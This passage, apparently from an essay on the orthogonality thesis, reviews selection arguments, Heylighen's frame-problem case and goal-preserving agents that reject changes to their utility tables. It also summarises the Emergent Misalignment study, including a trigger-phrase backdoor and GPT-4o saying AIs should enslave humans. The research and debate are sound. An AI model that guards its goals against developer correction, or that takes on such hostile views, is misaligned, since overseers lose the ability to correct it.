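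According to the essay, a narrow goal puts an AI at a continuing disadvantage. A paperclip maximizer must keep its concept of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes. It must also keep paperclips as its goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that directly values capability avoids most of these problems.

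Even a small handicap could be decisive, because selection repeats. A 5% handicap hardly mattered in Christiano's single race. Suppose instead that two populations of agents copy themselves, and one grows by a factor 1% smaller in each generation. After 1,000 generations, its size relative to the other is about 1/23,000 of what it was at the start. However, the essay doesn't estimate how large the handicap would be, and a paperclip maximizer could limit it by waiting until it had won before working out exactly what counts as a paperclip.

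One critic objected that both forms of the orthogonality thesis are about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design. The critic granted that competition favours some goals over others, and said no careful defender denies this. The essay's author replied that under the strong form, intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that the essay disputed this. The critic has the better reading of the weak form. The strong form is more vulnerable, because a real disadvantage to keeping a goal would count against it. In place of a reply to arguments from selection, Arbital's entry has only a note that someone should write one.

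Another commenter pointed out that an AI could learn where its goal came from and not mind. People know that evolution shaped their values, and they still care about their children.

The essay calls the possibility of lock-in, in which a single agent with a narrow goal defeats every rival before selection can weaken that goal, "the real crux". It answers that staying in control forever would also be a hard problem, and would keep rewarding intelligence. One reader wasn't convinced that it would be so hard, since the largest organisations have come to control a growing share of Earth's resources. Another doubted that selection favours intelligence at all, since ants do very well without much of it, and digital agents that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might too.

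The essay lists results that would count against its argument. They include capable models that keep their exact training targets through major changes in their concepts, and agents with rigid goals that regularly beat agents built to pursue intelligence. Nobody has yet compared these two kinds of agents at anything close to the scale needed to test the argument.

### Values learned from text

Language models pick up knowledge and values from the same writing. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them.

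Heylighen's argument relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possibilities are relevant. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2,000 possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to score. A language model goes straight to the continuations that human writing makes plausible, and these tend to be decent as well as accurate. He sees zero chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will suggest human flesh as a raw material. He thinks a system that judged everything by the number of paperclips would lose this filter and again face too many possibilities to evaluate. It could never finish listing the obstacles in its way, which would range from hurricanes to nesting birds.

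The frame problem is a good objection to any agent that tries to examine every option, whatever its goals. But a chess program has a single fixed goal and examines only a tiny fraction of possible games. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts depend on knowledge of a particular field. A paperclip maximizer could get that knowledge by learning from text, as a language model does, and use it to suggest plausible plans. It could then choose the plan it expected to produce the most paperclips, and train the part that makes suggestions on whatever had worked. The suggestions might at first reflect human scruples, but the frame problem wouldn't stop this training from removing them.

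### Goals that protect themselves

According to Arbital, we can expect a goal to last because an agent judges changes to its goal by the goal it has now. Its example is Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he foresees that taking it would lead to murders.

The four-room planner would do the same. Suppose the version with the paperclip table can replace that table with the tea table before it sets off. If it keeps the paperclip table, it will go left twice and make 10 paperclips. If it switches, it will go right and then left, and make 5. It scores both futures with its current table, so it keeps that table. The version with the tea table would refuse the opposite switch, because it would make three fewer cups if it switched. Arbital adds that work on self-modifying designs, which accept any utility function, had found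 no sign of a goal they must all end up with.

The argument covers only changes that the agent foresees and can score. It doesn't rule out a developer retraining the agent from outside. It also doesn't answer Taylor, because when the kitchen turns out to be two rooms, the old table has no score for either translation.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) offers a more direct challenge by denying that rational agents must preserve their goals. It distinguishes choosing good means to your ends from choosing your ends for good reasons. People who predict that an AI will protect its goal appeal only to the first. But an agent that drops the goal of making paperclips doesn't thereby neglect the means to any goal it has, because making paperclips is no longer one of its goals.

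Gandhi's case suggests a reply to the timing objection, since he decides about the pill while he still wants people to live, and taking it would be a bad means to that end. The planner's decision doesn't depend on what rationality requires, because its program scores a change of table like any other action. Even if the timing objection is right, it shows only that an agent could give up its goal without being irrational. To threaten the orthogonality thesis, it would have to show that capable agents must give up certain goals.

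### Two experiments on language models

Two studies from 2025 tested how preferences and abilities are related in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility with some random variation.

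The preferences of more capable models fitted this pattern better. Circular preferences like the trinket trader's were rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge also had utilities more similar to each other's.

The rise in consistency is what you would expect from Taylor's first argument. The growing similarity could suggest that intelligence makes particular goals more likely, but the models had also learned from much the same text. Separating the two explanations would require training equally capable models on very different material. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, and its choices moved in that direction, so a model of that kind can have preferences other than its original ones. A trend can't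 refute a claim about what is possible, but it is evidence about what present training methods tend to produce.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

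Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone weren't responsible. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model seemed normal unless someone used the phrase.

This experiment is more useful to defenders of orthogonality than a trend is, because one successful example can support a claim about possibility. The same architecture, with largely the same knowledge, produced two very different patterns of behaviour. The result is also awkward for Heylighen, because a little extra training made a language model say things he expects such models to avoid.

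But when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to change one narrow habit, much of its other behavior changed too. GPT-4o has no equivalent of the planner's utility table, which can be swapped without changing anything else. Trying to give a model one particular value by this kind of training may give it several others too. The experiment also falls well short of producing a capable paperclip maximizer, because a model that gives a hostile answer one time in five isn't an agent with a final goal.
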